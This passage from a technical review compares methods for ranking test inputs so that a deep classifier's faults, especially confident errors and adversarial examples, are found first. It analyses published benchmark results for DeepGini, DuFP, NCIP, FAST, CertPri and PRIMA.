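With uncertain correct images in the pool, 55 of the 80 networks retrained on selected data lost accuracy. Hu and colleagues conclude that such images harm retraining, but the accuracy measure exaggerates the harm. About 9% of the evaluation images were also of this kind, so the network classified all of them correctly before retraining, but only by a tiny margin. Almost any change to the weights would move the decision boundary and make the network misclassify some of them. If it misclassified a fifth of them, that alone would lower accuracy by nearly two percentage points, even if the network improved on other images. Retraining on randomly selected images, which doesn't favour uncertain ones, also lowered accuracy.

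With confident errors in the pool, DeepGini's gain fell from 4.04 to 2.29 points but was still well above random selection's. This is consistent with the prediction that uncertainty sampling leaves confident errors unlabelled, so the network learns only from the natural faults.

### Five attacks in one pool

Li and colleagues tested rankings on adversarial data from standard attacks. Each image received one of five attacks, chosen uniformly at random: the fast gradient sign method, BIM, projected gradient descent, Carlini–Wagner or DeepFool. For text they used TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words. Each final pool was half ordinary inputs and half attacked ones. The text came from AGNews (news stories) and DBPedia (encyclopedia entries). ImageNet-100 is a set of photographs in 100 classes.

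The last column of the table gives the estimated APFD of a perfect order, assuming every attack succeeded. All values are percentages. The coverage rankings use the total method.

| Dataset | DeepGini, clean | DeepGini, corrupted | DeepGini, adversarial | Margin, adversarial | NAC, adversarial | KMNC, adversarial | Perfect order, if every attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7 | 54.8 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 63.5 | 26.7 | 73.1 |
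| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 | 70.1 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 33.6 | 70.1 |
| SVHN | 88.7 | 87.8 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 69.4 | 27.5 | 73.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 67.1 | 54.1 | 72.2 |
| AGNews | 85.1 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 42.7 | 47.2 | 73.4 |
| DBPedia | 90.7 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 25.4 | 44.3 | 74.8 |

On the first three image collections, DeepGini's ranking fell from good to no better than chance. As predicted, MaxP, margin and entropy got worse along with it, and all four scores were within 1.2 points of each other on the adversarial pools.

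The attacks seem to have been much less successful on ImageNet-100, the apparent exception, so DeepGini's APFD of 84.3% there doesn't show that it can find confident errors when there are 100 classes. The best ranking had an APFD of 85.1%, which is possible only if at most 30% of the pool were faults. The unattacked half of the pool would account for about 6 of those percentage points. That leaves at most 24 points for the attacked half, so the network must have classified more than half of the attacked photographs correctly.

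Some attacks must have failed on the text collections too, because the scores are higher than a perfect order could achieve if every attack had succeeded. The good results for text also fit the theory, since word-replacement attacks of this type usually stop as soon as the label changes. But without the number of successful attacks, it is impossible to say how close DeepGini came to a perfect order.

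### What a mixture of attacks hides

DeepGini's ranking may still carry information despite scores near 50%, because the image pools mixed two kinds of attack. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool search for small changes to the image, while the other three usually work within a fixed limit on the size of the change.

In a pool of 1,000 SVHN images, the 500 ordinary ones include about 23 faults. The other 500 are attacks, 200 of them minimal and 300 with a fixed budget. If all the attacks succeed, and the natural faults and minimal attacks are ranked first and the fixed-budget attacks last, the faults occupy positions 1 to 223 and 701 to 1,000. The APFD is then 46%, fairly close to the 50.3% that Li and colleagues measured.

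A tester with 223 labels would find 223 faults with this ranking and about 117 with a random order. With 700 labels, the random order would find more, about 366 compared with 223. The average score doesn't show whether DeepGini could no longer find boundary cases or just had many confident errors at the end of its list. Separate scores for each attack would show which happened.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues varied the strength of one attack while keeping the network and images the same. They therefore did not test the prediction that a larger perturbation budget or a larger $\kappa$ should be enough to ruin a good ranking.

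### Signals in the hidden layers

Neuron activation coverage, which counts strongly active neurons, had the best result on the adversarial SVHN pool, with an APFD of 69.4% compared with about 50% for the output-based scores. Li and colleagues suggest that attacks may happen to activate rare internal states. That could explain the result on Fashion-MNIST, where the coverage ranking's APFD rose from 31.9% on clean images to 63.5% on the adversarial pool. On SVHN, however, it was already 67.0% on clean images, so natural and adversarial faults seem to have had a similar relation to coverage in that network. On adversarial DBPedia entries, the same ranking scored only 25.4%, so a tester could not rely on it without knowing in advance whether it would place faults early or late.

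KMNC's low scores suggest that the attacks left a strong trace somewhere in the hidden layers, even though the output probabilities showed almost no sign of them. Reversing a list turns an APFD of $a$ into $1-a$, so KMNC's order reversed would score 73.3% on adversarial Fashion-MNIST, 66.4% on CIFAR-10 and 72.5% on SVHN. These scores are higher than those of any ranking that Li and colleagues tested on the three pools, and the Fashion-MNIST score is about as good as that of a perfect order. The total version of KMNC puts inputs last when many neurons leave their training range, so the reversed order would put those inputs first.

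Ties could produce the same pattern if the software left tied images in their stored order, with the attacked half at the end. This is less likely because the surprise-coverage rankings had even more ties and scored about 50%. The reversed order would also be useless for natural errors. It would score between 49% and 51% on the clean versions of the three collections, so a tester would need to expect an attack before choosing it.

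In this benchmark, Li and colleagues ranked inputs by surprise coverage, as Feng and colleagues had done, instead of sorting them by surprise. These rankings are therefore not a fair test of surprise. Their APFDs on the three adversarial pools were between about 50% and 53%.

Li and colleagues' own method, DuFP, uses the last hidden layer to measure both ambiguity and atypicality. It scored 66.8% on adversarial Fashion-MNIST and 65.8% on SVHN, but only 55.6% on CIFAR-10. The last hidden layer therefore contained information about adversarial faults that the four output-based scores did not capture, at least in the Fashion-MNIST and SVHN networks.

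*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) reports that DSA and a kernel density estimate, both computed from the last hidden layer, usually found fewer adversarial faults than random selection. This would fit the idea that an attack can place an input among the training examples of the wrong class. But one random selection scored 1.06 on a measure that should never exceed 1. In another case, random selection scored 0.87 on a set of images, although the network got only 42% of them wrong. A score that high is possible only if the selection included most of the images, but then DSA could not have scored as low as the reported 0.39. These figures are too inconsistent to support a conclusion about surprise.

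### The first 500 labels and the rest of the list

Liu and colleagues provide a better comparison because they rank inputs by surprise itself and include a random order. They attacked images with the fast gradient sign method, BIM, projected gradient descent and Carlini–Wagner, then combined the results. The first three attacks had a perturbation limit of 8/255. Carlini–Wagner used $\kappa = 0$, so it stopped at the decision boundary.

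The measure was RAUC, both for the first 500 inputs and for the whole list. Entropy's average was 0.963 for the first 500 and 0.895 overall. Both numbers look high, but a random order scored 0.795 and 0.834. The difference between entropy and the random order, divided by the difference between a perfect and a random order, gives a fairer picture. The result is 0% for a ranking no better than chance and 100% for a perfect one:

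| Images and network | Clean images, whole list | Adversarial images, first 500 | Adversarial images, whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88% | 82% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 81% | 80% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 74% | 83% | 42% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 73% | 88% | 40% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-152 | 71% | 78% | 28% |
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet-201 | 65% | 78% | −2% |

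With a budget of 500 labels, entropy worked about as well on adversarial images as it did over the full list of clean ones. Over the full adversarial list, it lost much of its advantage, and it did slightly worse than chance on one network for TinyImageNet, an image collection with 200 classes.

The mixture of attacks probably explains much of the difference. If every CIFAR-10 test image went through all four attacks, the pool contained 40,000 images, about 10,000 of them from Carlini–Wagner. Those images could fill the first 500 places in a ranking without including any confident errors. The good early result therefore supports the prediction for attacks that stop at the boundary, but it does not show where the ranking places images from the other attacks.

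This pool also differs from Li and colleagues' in containing only attacked images, so every correct prediction is for an image on which the attack failed. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the random order's score implies that these made up about a third of the images. A failed attack may still make the network less certain, which would put the image ahead of confident errors on a tester's list. Including unattacked images could give a better or worse result, depending on how confident the network is about them.

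DSA did no better than entropy on the whole list, with an average of 0.898, and LSA averaged 0.886. These results are consistent with the prediction that surprise alone, much like the output, is poor at finding confident errors when an attack moves the activations close to those of the wrong class. Two rankings that use information saved during training did better, with averages of 0.946 for TDPR and 0.937 for NCIP, which Liu and colleagues introduce. On the scale in the table, these are about 67% and 62%, compared with 37% for entropy.

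The margin score gave mixed results, although in theory it should be the most reliable output-based score for attacks that end in a two-way tie. It was the best of the four scores for the first 500 CIFAR-10 images with both networks, reaching 0.974 on VGG-11, where entropy scored 0.932. But on TinyImageNet with ResNet-152 it scored 0.877, below both a random order (0.933) and DeepGini (0.986).

The high error rate is a likely explanation, since about nine in ten images in that pool were faults. If two classes are almost tied and one of them is usually right, the image is less likely to be a fault than the average image in the pool. An image with its probability spread over many of the 200 classes is then a better choice for testing. In a pool where most predictions are correct, a two-way tie would instead be a sign of a possible fault.

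### Confident errors without an attacker

Output-based rankings can also perform poorly on ordinary inputs. Liu and colleagues tested a transformer on film reviews with no attack or corruption, and it classified 75.46% of them correctly. Ranking by entropy gave a RAUC of 0.725 on the full list, compared with 0.574 for a random order. Entropy therefore covered only 35% of the distance between random and perfect, the same percentage as for the attacked CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-18.

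With only two classes, switching to another output-based score could not help. A misclassified review ranked ahead of a correctly classified one in about 68% of pairs, so in nearly a third of pairs the network was more confident in its mistake. NCIP reached 0.844 on the same reviews, so earlier stages of training provided some information that the final probabilities did not contain.

A convolutional network, which looks for local patterns of words, was easier to test on the same film-review task. Its accuracy was 80.30%, and ordering the inputs by entropy covered 52% of the distance to a perfect order. How often a model is confidently wrong depends on the model as well as the inputs.

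Corrupted images can cause the same problem, but the evidence is less clear. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, DeepGini's APFD on corrupted Fashion-MNIST images was only 54.8%, and the other three output-based scores were almost identical. The low score could reflect confident errors or a network that got most of the images wrong. The best ranking reached 58.9%, so the error rate can't have been above 82%. At about that rate, DeepGini would still have ranked a fault above a correct prediction roughly three times out of four.

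Weiss and Tonella's accuracy measurements suggest a less favourable reading. Judging by accuracy on the clean and mixed sets, their networks misclassified about 46% of corrupted Fashion-MNIST images. If Li and colleagues' network had a similar error rate, a perfect order would have scored 77%, and DeepGini would have put a fault ahead of a correct prediction only about 59% of the time. SVHN shows no sign of this problem, as DeepGini scored 88.7% on clean images and 87.8% on corrupted ones, although attacks reduced its score to chance.

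Liu and colleagues report only a small experiment on language models that generate text, using GPT-2, OPT-125M and a collection of Wikipedia text. Since there was no single correct class, they counted an output as a failure if it had a low BLEU-2 score, which measures how many words and word pairs it shares with a reference text. NCIP scored 0.587 on GPT-2, compared with 0.596 for the best method, and had the best score on OPT-125M, at 0.706. A low BLEU-2 score may only mean that the model used different words, so these results are weak evidence of how well any ranking finds a model's confident false statements.

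## Scores that look beyond the model's own confidence

Every output-based score gives the same rank to two inputs with the same output probabilities. Finding confident errors therefore requires another measurement that differs between errors and equally confident correct predictions.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 inputs a top probability of 0.99, and 50 of them are faults. A second score that flags 80% of the faults and 5% of the correct predictions would flag about 88 inputs, 40 of them faults. A tester who labels the flagged inputs would find a fault in nearly half of them, compared with one in 20 when choosing from the 1,000 at random. But even a good second score produces mostly false alarms when confident errors are rare. If only ten of the 1,000 inputs were faults, the same score would flag about 58 inputs, eight of them faults.

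### Noise in the labels and lack of data

More labels can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the labels. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, conjecture that active learning works better when it queries inputs with high epistemic uncertainty, because labels for other inputs add little information.

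To measure the two kinds separately, they adopt a model from earlier work and apply it to problems with two classes, here A and B. Take the training examples near an input, and let $\theta$ be the unknown probability of class A in that neighbourhood. The plausibility $\pi(\theta)$ is the likelihood of the observed labels under $\theta$, divided by the highest likelihood that any value gives. The support for each class is then

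$$s_A = \max_\theta \min\left[\pi(\theta),\, 2\theta - 1\right], \qquad s_B = \max_\theta \min\left[\pi(\theta),\, 1 - 2\theta\right]$$

A class has strong support if some plausible $\theta$ clearly favours it. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two supports, and aleatoric uncertainty is one minus the larger.

| Training examples nearby | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
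| 1 of A, 1 of B | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 10 of A, 10 of B | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 of B | 0.001 | 0 |

A classifier that predicts the local share of each class would output (0.5, 0.5) for both the second and the third row, so DeepGini would give them the same score. Neither kind of uncertainty reveals the error in the last row, where an input of class A has hidden activations surrounded by training examples of B. Both are close to zero, although the prediction is wrong.

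### Disagreement between models

Neural networks have too many possible weight settings for anyone to check them all, so active learners usually compare a handful of models. BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, is the mutual information score that separates two models predicting (0.5, 0.5) from two that confidently contradict each other. For $M$ models with predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$, average prediction $\bar p$ and entropy $H$,

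$$\text{BALD}(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\left(p^{(m)}\right)$$

Suppose the model under test and three others each give a wrong class a probability of 0.99, while a fifth gives it 0.01. The average probability is 0.794, and BALD, which measures disagreement between the models, is 0.45 out of a possible 0.69. The tested model's own DeepGini score is 0.02. Ranking by BALD instead of DeepGini would therefore move this confident error from the bottom of the list to somewhere near the top.

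If the fifth model makes the same mistake, BALD is zero. Entropy is never negative, so BALD can't exceed $H(\bar p)$, which is 0.056 when the average top probability is 0.99. Disagreement can therefore reveal a confident error made by one model, but not one shared by the whole group.

Models often share mistakes because they share training data. If every training photograph of a boat shows water and no photograph of a truck does, five networks may all classify a truck in a flood as a boat. The networks may be more likely to disagree on an adversarial image, because an attack computed from one network's gradients does not necessarily fool the others. An attacker who can obtain the other networks could still optimise against all of them.

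Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on during testing, which takes little compute and gets several models out of one. These models share all their weights, so they are likely to share more mistakes than separately trained networks would. *Active Data Discovery*, by Kothawade, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), notes that BatchBALD, a version of BALD for choosing many inputs at once, needs a large number of dropout samples.

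Many tests of dropout don't measure disagreement between runs. In *FAST*, Chen and colleagues averaged the predictions of 50 dropout runs and computed DeepGini from the average, which mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. Across eight image classifiers, this method had a mean APFD of 82.3% on clean data, compared with 83.0% for ordinary DeepGini, and the two were level on corrupted data. Ranking 10,000 inputs took about 19 minutes with dropout and less than five seconds with ordinary DeepGini.

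### Neighbours among the training examples

DuFP, the method of Li and colleagues, looks for both ambiguity and atypicality in the last hidden layer. It scales each activation vector to length one, which gives a vector $z$, and groups the training vectors by their true class. For each class $c$ it then finds $r_c(z)$, the distance from the test input to its $k_c$-th nearest neighbour in that class. A short distance means that the class is dense there:

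$$\hat f(z \mid c) = \frac{\eta}{V_d\, r_c(z)^d}, \qquad k_c = \eta\, n_c$$

Here $d$ is the number of neurons in the layer, $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius one in $d$ dimensions, and $n_c$ is the number of training examples in the class. The share $\eta$ is $0.3/\sqrt{N}$ for a training set of size $N$. For the 60,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST, this gives about seven neighbours in each class.

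The ambiguity score divides the estimated probability of the strongest rival class $c^*$ by that of the predicted class $\hat c$. The atypicality score is one over the density of the predicted class:

$$s_{\text{amb}} = \frac{n_{c^*}\,\hat f(z \mid c^*)}{n_{\hat c}\,\hat f(z \mid \hat c)}, \qquad s_{\text{atyp}} = \frac{1}{\hat f(z \mid \hat c)}$$

DuFP takes the logarithm of each score and rescales it so the lowest value in the test pool becomes 0 and the highest 1. The final score is $(1-\lambda)$ times the rescaled ambiguity plus $\lambda$ times the rescaled atypicality, with $\lambda = 0.2$ in most cases.

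When all classes are the same size, this is simpler than it looks. The logarithm of the ambiguity score is $d\log(r_{\hat c}/r_{c^*})$, and that of the atypicality score is $d\log r_{\hat c}$ plus a constant. Rescaling removes both $d$ and the constant, so only the two distances matter. Five invented inputs show how they combine:

| Input | $r_{\hat c}$ | $r_{c^*}$ | Ambiguity | Atypicality | Combined |
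|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, among its own class | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault at the boundary | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Correct, slightly ambiguous | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Confident fault, far from the training data | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Confident fault, among the wrong class | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ambiguity alone would rank the slightly ambiguous correct input above the confident fault that lies far from the training data, but including atypicality reverses that order. DuFP can also detect a confident error whose neighbours mostly belong to a class other than the predicted one, since the ambiguity ratio is then above one. It cannot detect the last fault in the table, which has the same distances as an ordinary input. It also cannot detect an activation vector with a normal direction but an abnormal length, because it discards the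 length at the start.

Because the rescaling uses the most extreme inputs in the pool, adding a single outlier can change the order of the other inputs.

Li and colleagues tested how much ambiguity and atypicality each contribute by varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. APFD typically rose at first and then gradually fell, so a mixture beat either score alone, though ambiguity contributed more. For ImageNet-100, they used held-out training data to select $\lambda = 0.01$, which leaves atypicality almost no influence. They attribute this to the dataset having many classes with few examples each. They also replaced the nearest-neighbour estimate with four other density estimates, including a kernel estimate and a mixture of Gaussians, and all four did worse.

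The benefit on clean data varies in the same way. On DBPedia, where a perfect order would score 99.5%, DuFP achieved an APFD of 95.6%, compared with 90.8% for the margin score. On ImageNet-100, APFD rose only from 87.0% to 87.4%.

Li and colleagues describe MaxP as another measure of atypicality, though a confident output is poor evidence that an input resembles the training data. They describe the margin score as a measure of ambiguity. Their results give little reason to separate the two scores, whose APFDs never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points over 18 test pools.

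### Changes of mind during training

NCIP, from Liu and colleagues, compares the finished network with saved copies of itself from earlier in training, called checkpoints. It relies on neural collapse, the tendency of a network late in training to spread its classes out at equal angles. The method works in four steps:

1. For each checkpoint in the last 90% of training, measure how much the angles between the final layer's class weight vectors vary, using the standard deviation of their cosines.
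2. Start with the final checkpoint, then repeatedly add the one whose value is farthest from those already chosen, until there are 30.
3. For each test input, average how far the checkpoints' predictions lie from the final prediction.
4. Standardise this average and one minus the final margin, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the pool, and add them.

Step 2 is the greedy rule from core-set selection, applied to checkpoints instead of inputs. The distance in step 3 is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. With two classes, this is the size of the change in either probability. If the final network gives one class 0.98 and three earlier checkpoints give it 0.98, 0.60 and 0.30, the checkpoints' distances from the final network are 0, 0.38 and 0.68. Averaging these with the final network's distance of 0 from itself gives 0.27. An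 input that had 0.98 throughout would score 0, although its final margin is the same.

NCIP can expose a confident error if the network's prediction became wrong late in training or kept changing, but not if it was wrong early and stayed the same, as can happen when training labels are consistently wrong. Attacks computed from the finished network may not fool earlier checkpoints, which would help to explain why NCIP ranked adversarial images better than entropy did. An attack on all the checkpoints at once would remove that advantage.

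The choice of checkpoints matters more than the basic idea of ranking by changes in prediction. Over 14 combinations of dataset and network, that ranking alone gave an average RAUC of 0.885 on clean data, about the same as entropy's 0.882. Selecting checkpoints by their angles raised it to 0.903, and adding the margin raised it to 0.909. Most of the improvement from selection came from one transformer trained on film reviews, where RAUC rose from 0.715 to 0.851.

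TDPR, which did slightly better than NCIP on adversarial images, also uses the training history. It turns each input's sequence of predictions into features and trains a separate model on these features to rank inputs. Unlike NCIP, TDPR therefore needs labelled examples.

### Altering the input or the network

PRIMA makes many slightly altered copies of the input and of the network, called mutants, and records how the predictions change. It then uses inputs whose faults are already known to train a ranking model to recognise which patterns of change go with mistakes.

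The faults PRIMA can find depend on the labelled faults in its training data. Suppose altered networks change the predicted label in 30 of 100 runs for a typical boundary fault, in two for a correct prediction, and in none for a confident error. A fixed rule that ranks fragile predictions first would put the confident errors last. A learned ranking could put them ahead of the correct predictions, but only if its training examples included confident errors. *CertPri*, by Zheng, Chen and Jin (2023), notes that PRIMA's effectiveness depends on the size and class balance of its training data.

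Evidence is mixed on whether the extra computation is worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues report that PRIMA improves on confidence-based methods by 10% on average but takes more than 100 times as much computation. In Li and colleagues' tests on clean images, PRIMA had a higher APFD than DeepGini on Fashion-MNIST (85.4% against 83.7%) but a lower one on CIFAR-10 (70.0% against 77.2%) and SVHN (82.5% against 88.7%).

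Rahman and Eisty adapt mutation to models that return only a label. Their learning-based testing trains a small stand-in network to copy the tested model's answers. It repeatedly alters the training inputs in directions that change the stand-in's output, keeps those on which the two models disagree, and retrains the stand-in. It then mutates the stand-in by adding noise to weights or by inverting or swapping neurons. For each adversarial input, it counts how many mutants answer differently from the stand-in. A sequential statistical test stops the count once the input is clearly more or clearly less sensitive than ordinary inputs.

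This procedure uses no probabilities, so an overconfident softmax can't affect it directly. But a confident error far inside the wrong class should survive most mutations. The stand-in model may also fail to reproduce the behaviour that caused the error, since it was a small digit-recognition network imitating much larger ones. The method's APFD stayed between 0.494 and 0.505 in all 24 experiments, no better than a random order of the selected inputs. On one of the two attacks, it also found a smaller share of faults than DeepGini in eight of 12 comparisons. Other figures in the same experiments are impossible, so this negative result is weak evidence.

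FAST alters the network in a more targeted way. It starts from training images that the model classifies correctly with a confidence above 0.9. For each class, it switches off one hidden feature at a time and measures how far the average confidence falls. FAST treats features as redundant for that class if removing them makes little difference. For each test input, it switches off the features redundant for the predicted class, recomputes the probabilities and applies DeepGini or another output-based score.

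A two-class model might classify one input correctly and another incorrectly, with the predicted class's raw score 6 higher than the other class's in both cases. For the correct prediction, features that usually support the class might contribute 5.5 of that difference. For the incorrect one, they might contribute only 2, with the other 4 coming from a feature that seldom matters for the class. Both inputs start with a DeepGini score of 0.005. After FAST removes the redundant features, the score rises to 0.008 for the correct prediction and 0.21 for the incorrect one. If an adversarial image instead activates the features that normally identify the wrong class, FAST barely changes the model's confidence.

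In Chen and colleagues' experiments, FAST raised DeepGini's mean APFD from 83.0% to 85.4% on clean images and from 71.2% to 73.6% on corrupted ones. But in Li and colleagues' experiments, FAST scored lower than DeepGini in 14 of 18 pools, and more than six points lower on clean ImageNet-100. Jialuo Chen is an author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the difference. The benefit may depend heavily on the network and on which layer and how many features the tester chooses.

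### Distance to a different answer

Zheng and colleagues measure how far an input would have to move to make the model surer of its existing answer. Their idea is that correct predictions are already stable and cost a lot to move, while mistaken ones give way easily. CertPri puts the inputs with the lowest cost first. If the predicted class has probability $p$, a lower bound on the cost is

$$\gamma = \frac{t - p}{L}, \qquad t = \min\{p\,(1 + \log(1+p)),\; 1\}$$

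The target $t$ is a higher probability, and $L$ is the steepest rate at which the difference $t - p$ can change as the input changes. With natural logarithms, the target is 1 for every $p$ above about 0.66, and the numerator is then $1-p$, the least confidence score. Taken alone, this would put the most confident predictions first. But the softmax also flattens out as $p$ approaches 1. With two classes, the slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the slope of the gap between the raw scores. If $L$ is close to the slope at the input itself, the factor $1-p$ cancels and the cost is about

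$$\frac{1}{p \times \text{slope of the raw gap}}$$

Confidence has little effect on the movement cost. At $p = 0.98$, the cost is 0.34 if the raw gap has a slope of 3 and 1.02 if it has a slope of 1. CertPri can therefore prioritise a confident error in a region where small changes to the input have large effects, but not one in a flat region.

An experiment in *CertPri* supports the idea that movement costs carry information beyond the model's confidence. Zheng and colleagues divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into ten groups by top probability and found that movement costs differed significantly between correct and incorrect predictions. The method's formal guarantee covers the minimum distance to the target, not the order of faults, and in practice CertPri has to estimate $L$ from gradients. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, CertPri did worse than DeepGini in six of nine image pools.

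Adversarial distance is a related guide. It measures the smallest change to an input that would change its label. For a linear model, it is the raw gap divided by the gap's slope. A prediction with a gap of 6 and a slope of 3 is two units from the boundary, while one with a gap of 4 and a slope of 1 is four units away. Ranking by shortest distance would put the prediction with the gap of 6 first, even though it is the more confident one.

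Suppose a fixed-budget attack makes the model misclassify an image it had classified correctly, changing the image by at most $\epsilon$. Undoing the change restores the correct label, so the attacked image lies within $\epsilon$ of a decision boundary, however confident the model is. The original image is also within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, because the attack crossed one. Distance to the nearest boundary therefore separates attacked images from natural ones only if most natural images lie farther than $\epsilon$ from any boundary, which adversarial training tries to achieve. Natural images that the model confidently misclassifies can also lie farther than $\epsilon$ from any boundary.

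### Searching for unknown unknowns

Some researchers call confident errors "unknown unknowns", because the model's confidence score gives its user no sign of them. Jethava cites a 2011 study in which Attenberg and colleagues challenged people to find inputs that cause such errors. This approach uses people's guesses about where the model might fail instead of the model's score.

A 2017 method by Lakkaraju and colleagues, which Jethava summarises, needs neither the training data nor any change to the classifier. It divides the test data into groups that share patterns, then labels random inputs from selected groups. It treats the choice of group as a multi-armed bandit problem, so it labels more inputs from groups that have yielded errors but still occasionally samples the others.

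Suppose 1,000 confident predictions fall into 20 groups of 50, and one group contains 40 faults while the rest contain none. Labelling two inputs from each group takes 40 labels and has a 96% chance of finding at least one fault. If it does, labelling the other 48 inputs in that group finds the rest, for a total of 88 labels. Labelling 88 inputs at random would find 3.5 faults on average. If the 40 faults were spread evenly over the groups, the active search would have no advantage.

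Kothawade and colleagues address a different problem, in which some classes are missing from the labelled data. A model that has learned only the digits 0 and 1 must misclassify every 2, sometimes with high confidence. Their method first selects inputs whose hidden activations are unlike those of the labelled data. Once people have identified some examples of new classes, it looks for more inputs like them. The first stage would miss an adversarial image whose activations resemble those of a familiar class. If someone found one such image by other means, the second stage could still help find any similar ones left in the pool.

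### A random share of the budget

A tester can also set aside some labels for inputs drawn uniformly at random. With a budget of 1,000, one label in ten is 100 labels. If confident errors make up 5% of the pool, the random labels should uncover

$$100 \times 0.05 = 5$$

of them on average, whatever the score says about them. The chance of finding none is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. An attacker who knows the ranking score can't lower these odds except by submitting fewer bad inputs.

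The random sample replaces the last 100 places on the ranked part of the list. If 10% of the inputs there are faults, the tester misses about ten faults but finds five confident errors, plus any ordinary faults in the random sample. That may be worthwhile when the ranked list would never reach the confident errors. The tester can also learn from five examples what went wrong and where to look next. The method works poorly for rare errors. If confident errors made up only 0.1% of the pool, the tester would need 1,000 random labels to expect a single one.

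If a group makes up 5% of the pool, 59 random labels are enough for a 95% chance of including at least one of its members. This takes a total budget of 590 labels if one in ten is chosen at random, and 1,180 if one in 20 is.

Jethava's alternative adds a small weight $\chi$ to every class probability before computing entropy, then draws inputs with probability proportional to the result. Every input therefore has some chance of selection, but uncertain inputs are still favoured. Jethava proves a lower bound on the chance of reaching such a group. With ten classes and $\chi = 0.05$, the bound guarantees the same 95% chance after 161 labels. With $\chi = 0.01$, the bound on the chance per draw is negative and therefore uninformative.

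Choosing a small share of inputs at random may not be enough for an active learner. On the forest-cover data where uncertainty sampling did badly, making 5% of the choices random raised accuracy only from 55.4% to 59.8%. Drawing every input with weighted probabilities raised it to 69.4%, practically the same as random sampling.

### What the extra information costs

Li and colleagues timed several methods on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10:

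| Method | What it needs besides the output probabilities | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | Nothing | 0.03 seconds |
| FAST | Labelled training data and a hidden layer | 7 seconds |
| DuFP | Labelled training data and a hidden layer | 11 seconds |
| CertPri | Gradients, or repeated queries to estimate them | 16 minutes |
| PRIMA | Known faults and many altered inputs and networks | 48 minutes |

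DeepGini's time probably excludes running the network. The methods' running times also grow at different rates. DuFP took 19 minutes on DBPedia, which has 560,000 training texts to search for neighbours, and FAST took an hour and a half.

NCIP needs saved checkpoints, but not the training data. On Liu and colleagues' computers, choosing checkpoints for a CIFAR-10 network took 20 seconds and only had to be done once. Ranking the images took 34 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for output-based scores. Training TDPR's ranking model for the largest network took more than two hours.

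Annotators' time often costs more than computing time. In the 48 minutes PRIMA takes to run, one annotator could label about 290 inputs at ten seconds each, but the computer can run overnight. When each label requires a specialist, a better list justifies almost any of these running times.

Which scores a company can use depends on its access to the model. A company that trained its own model can keep the checkpoints and training data, but one that tests a supplier's model may receive only predictions, which rules out DuFP, FAST and NCIP. It could still query the model repeatedly, train a stand-in model, search groups of inputs or label some inputs at random. The last two work even if the supplier provides only the predicted label.
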